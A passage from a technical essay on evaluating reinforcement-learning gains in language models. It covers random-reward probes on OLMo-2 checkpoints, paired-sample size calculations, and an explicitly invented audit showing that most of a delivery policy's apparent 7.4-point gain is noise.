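Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards to measure what a model could already do. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. A version from early in pretraining gained almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. One from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards but 4.3 from random ones. A version trained slightly longer, on selected data, gained 26.8 points on average from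 random rewards. The paper proves that the random-reward runs would be the same with any other answer key, so these rewards could not have taught the model which answers were right.

However, the gains were unstable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8 points, and the average gain across 12 versions from this later stage ranged from −11.8 to +26.8. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but picking it requires the correct answers, which random rewards are meant to exclude. Averaging over all runs avoids this problem.

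### How large the final evaluation must be

Suppose one policy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. If each faces separate cases, detecting the difference by the medical standard takes about 1,560 cases per policy. Scoring both on the same cases with common random numbers takes fewer. If ρ is the correlation between their results, then

variance of the difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

For ρ = 0.8, this is 0.2475 + 0.25 − 0.398 = 0.0995, and the number of paired cases is

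n = 7.85 × 0.0995 / 0.05² ≈ 312

That is a fifth as many. A correlation of 0.5 would require about 780 pairs, and a correlation of −0.5 would require about 2,340, which is more than the test would need with separate cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that also allows for several answers per question.

With a correlation of 0.8, the two policies get different results in about 10% of cases. The better policy alone succeeds in 7.6% of cases and the worse one alone in 2.6%, or about 24 and 8 of the 312. For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test, which compares those two counts.

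In Sharma's tax simulations, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With 44 runs, the paired 95% interval for one effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027, a clear reduction. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to +0.018, which is inconclusive. The policies in each comparison differed only in whether they could pay a basic income, so less similar policies may have lower correlations.

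Luck must be independent across the 312 pairs. Miller found that treating related questions as independent could make a standard error three times too small. Asking a policy about the same case repeatedly also adds less information than asking about new cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers from the randomness in which questions it faces, and repeated answers reduce only the first.

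These calculations compare two finished policies. Comparing two training methods takes several runs of each, because one run may have had lucky training outcomes.

### An invented audit

This example and its figures are invented. A delivery company trains a language model to pick one of two carriers for 40 equally common kinds of parcel. The reward is 1 if a parcel arrives on time. Training reuses 1,600 recorded deliveries, 20 per carrier for each kind, until the policy picks the carrier with the better record for each kind of parcel. On those records, its on-time rate rises from 50% to 57.4%.

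The company doesn't know that, for 30 of the kinds, both carriers are on time 50% of the time. For the other ten, one carrier is on time 60% of the time and the other 40%.

Before the audit, the company decides that at least half of the gain must remain when the outcomes are redrawn, and that two retrained policies must agree on at least 80% of the kinds. Its simulator uses separate records from other companies.

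| Test | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 parcels with redrawn outcomes | 52% on time, against 50% for random choice | Fail |
| Ten new runs, each on 1,600 other outcomes | About 57% on each run's own record, but two runs agree on only 58% of kinds | Fail |
| 1,000 later parcels for each policy | 52% on time, against 50% for random choice | Inconclusive |
| 100 planted parcels with stated on-time rates | Better carrier chosen for 97, the same as before training | Pass |
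| Carriers listed in the opposite order | 3% of choices change, the same as when repeating a case | Pass |
| Five runs with random rewards | 50% on time under redrawn outcomes | Pass |

Only about 2 points of the 7.4-point gain are real. Comparing the new runs' scores would not have shown this, because every run did equally well on its own lucky record. The random-reward runs gained nothing, which suggests that the 2 points came from information in the outcomes. The later parcels can't confirm such a small gain, since the margin of error is 4.4 points either way. Confirming it would take about 9,800 parcels per policy.

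The new runs also show which choices to trust. For eight kinds of parcel, at least nine of the ten runs pick the same carrier. If the carriers were equally good for all 40 kinds, that much agreement would occur for about one kind on average. The company keeps the majority choice for those eight kinds and divides the other 32 evenly between the carriers while it collects more outcomes. It reports a gain of 2 points instead of 7.4.
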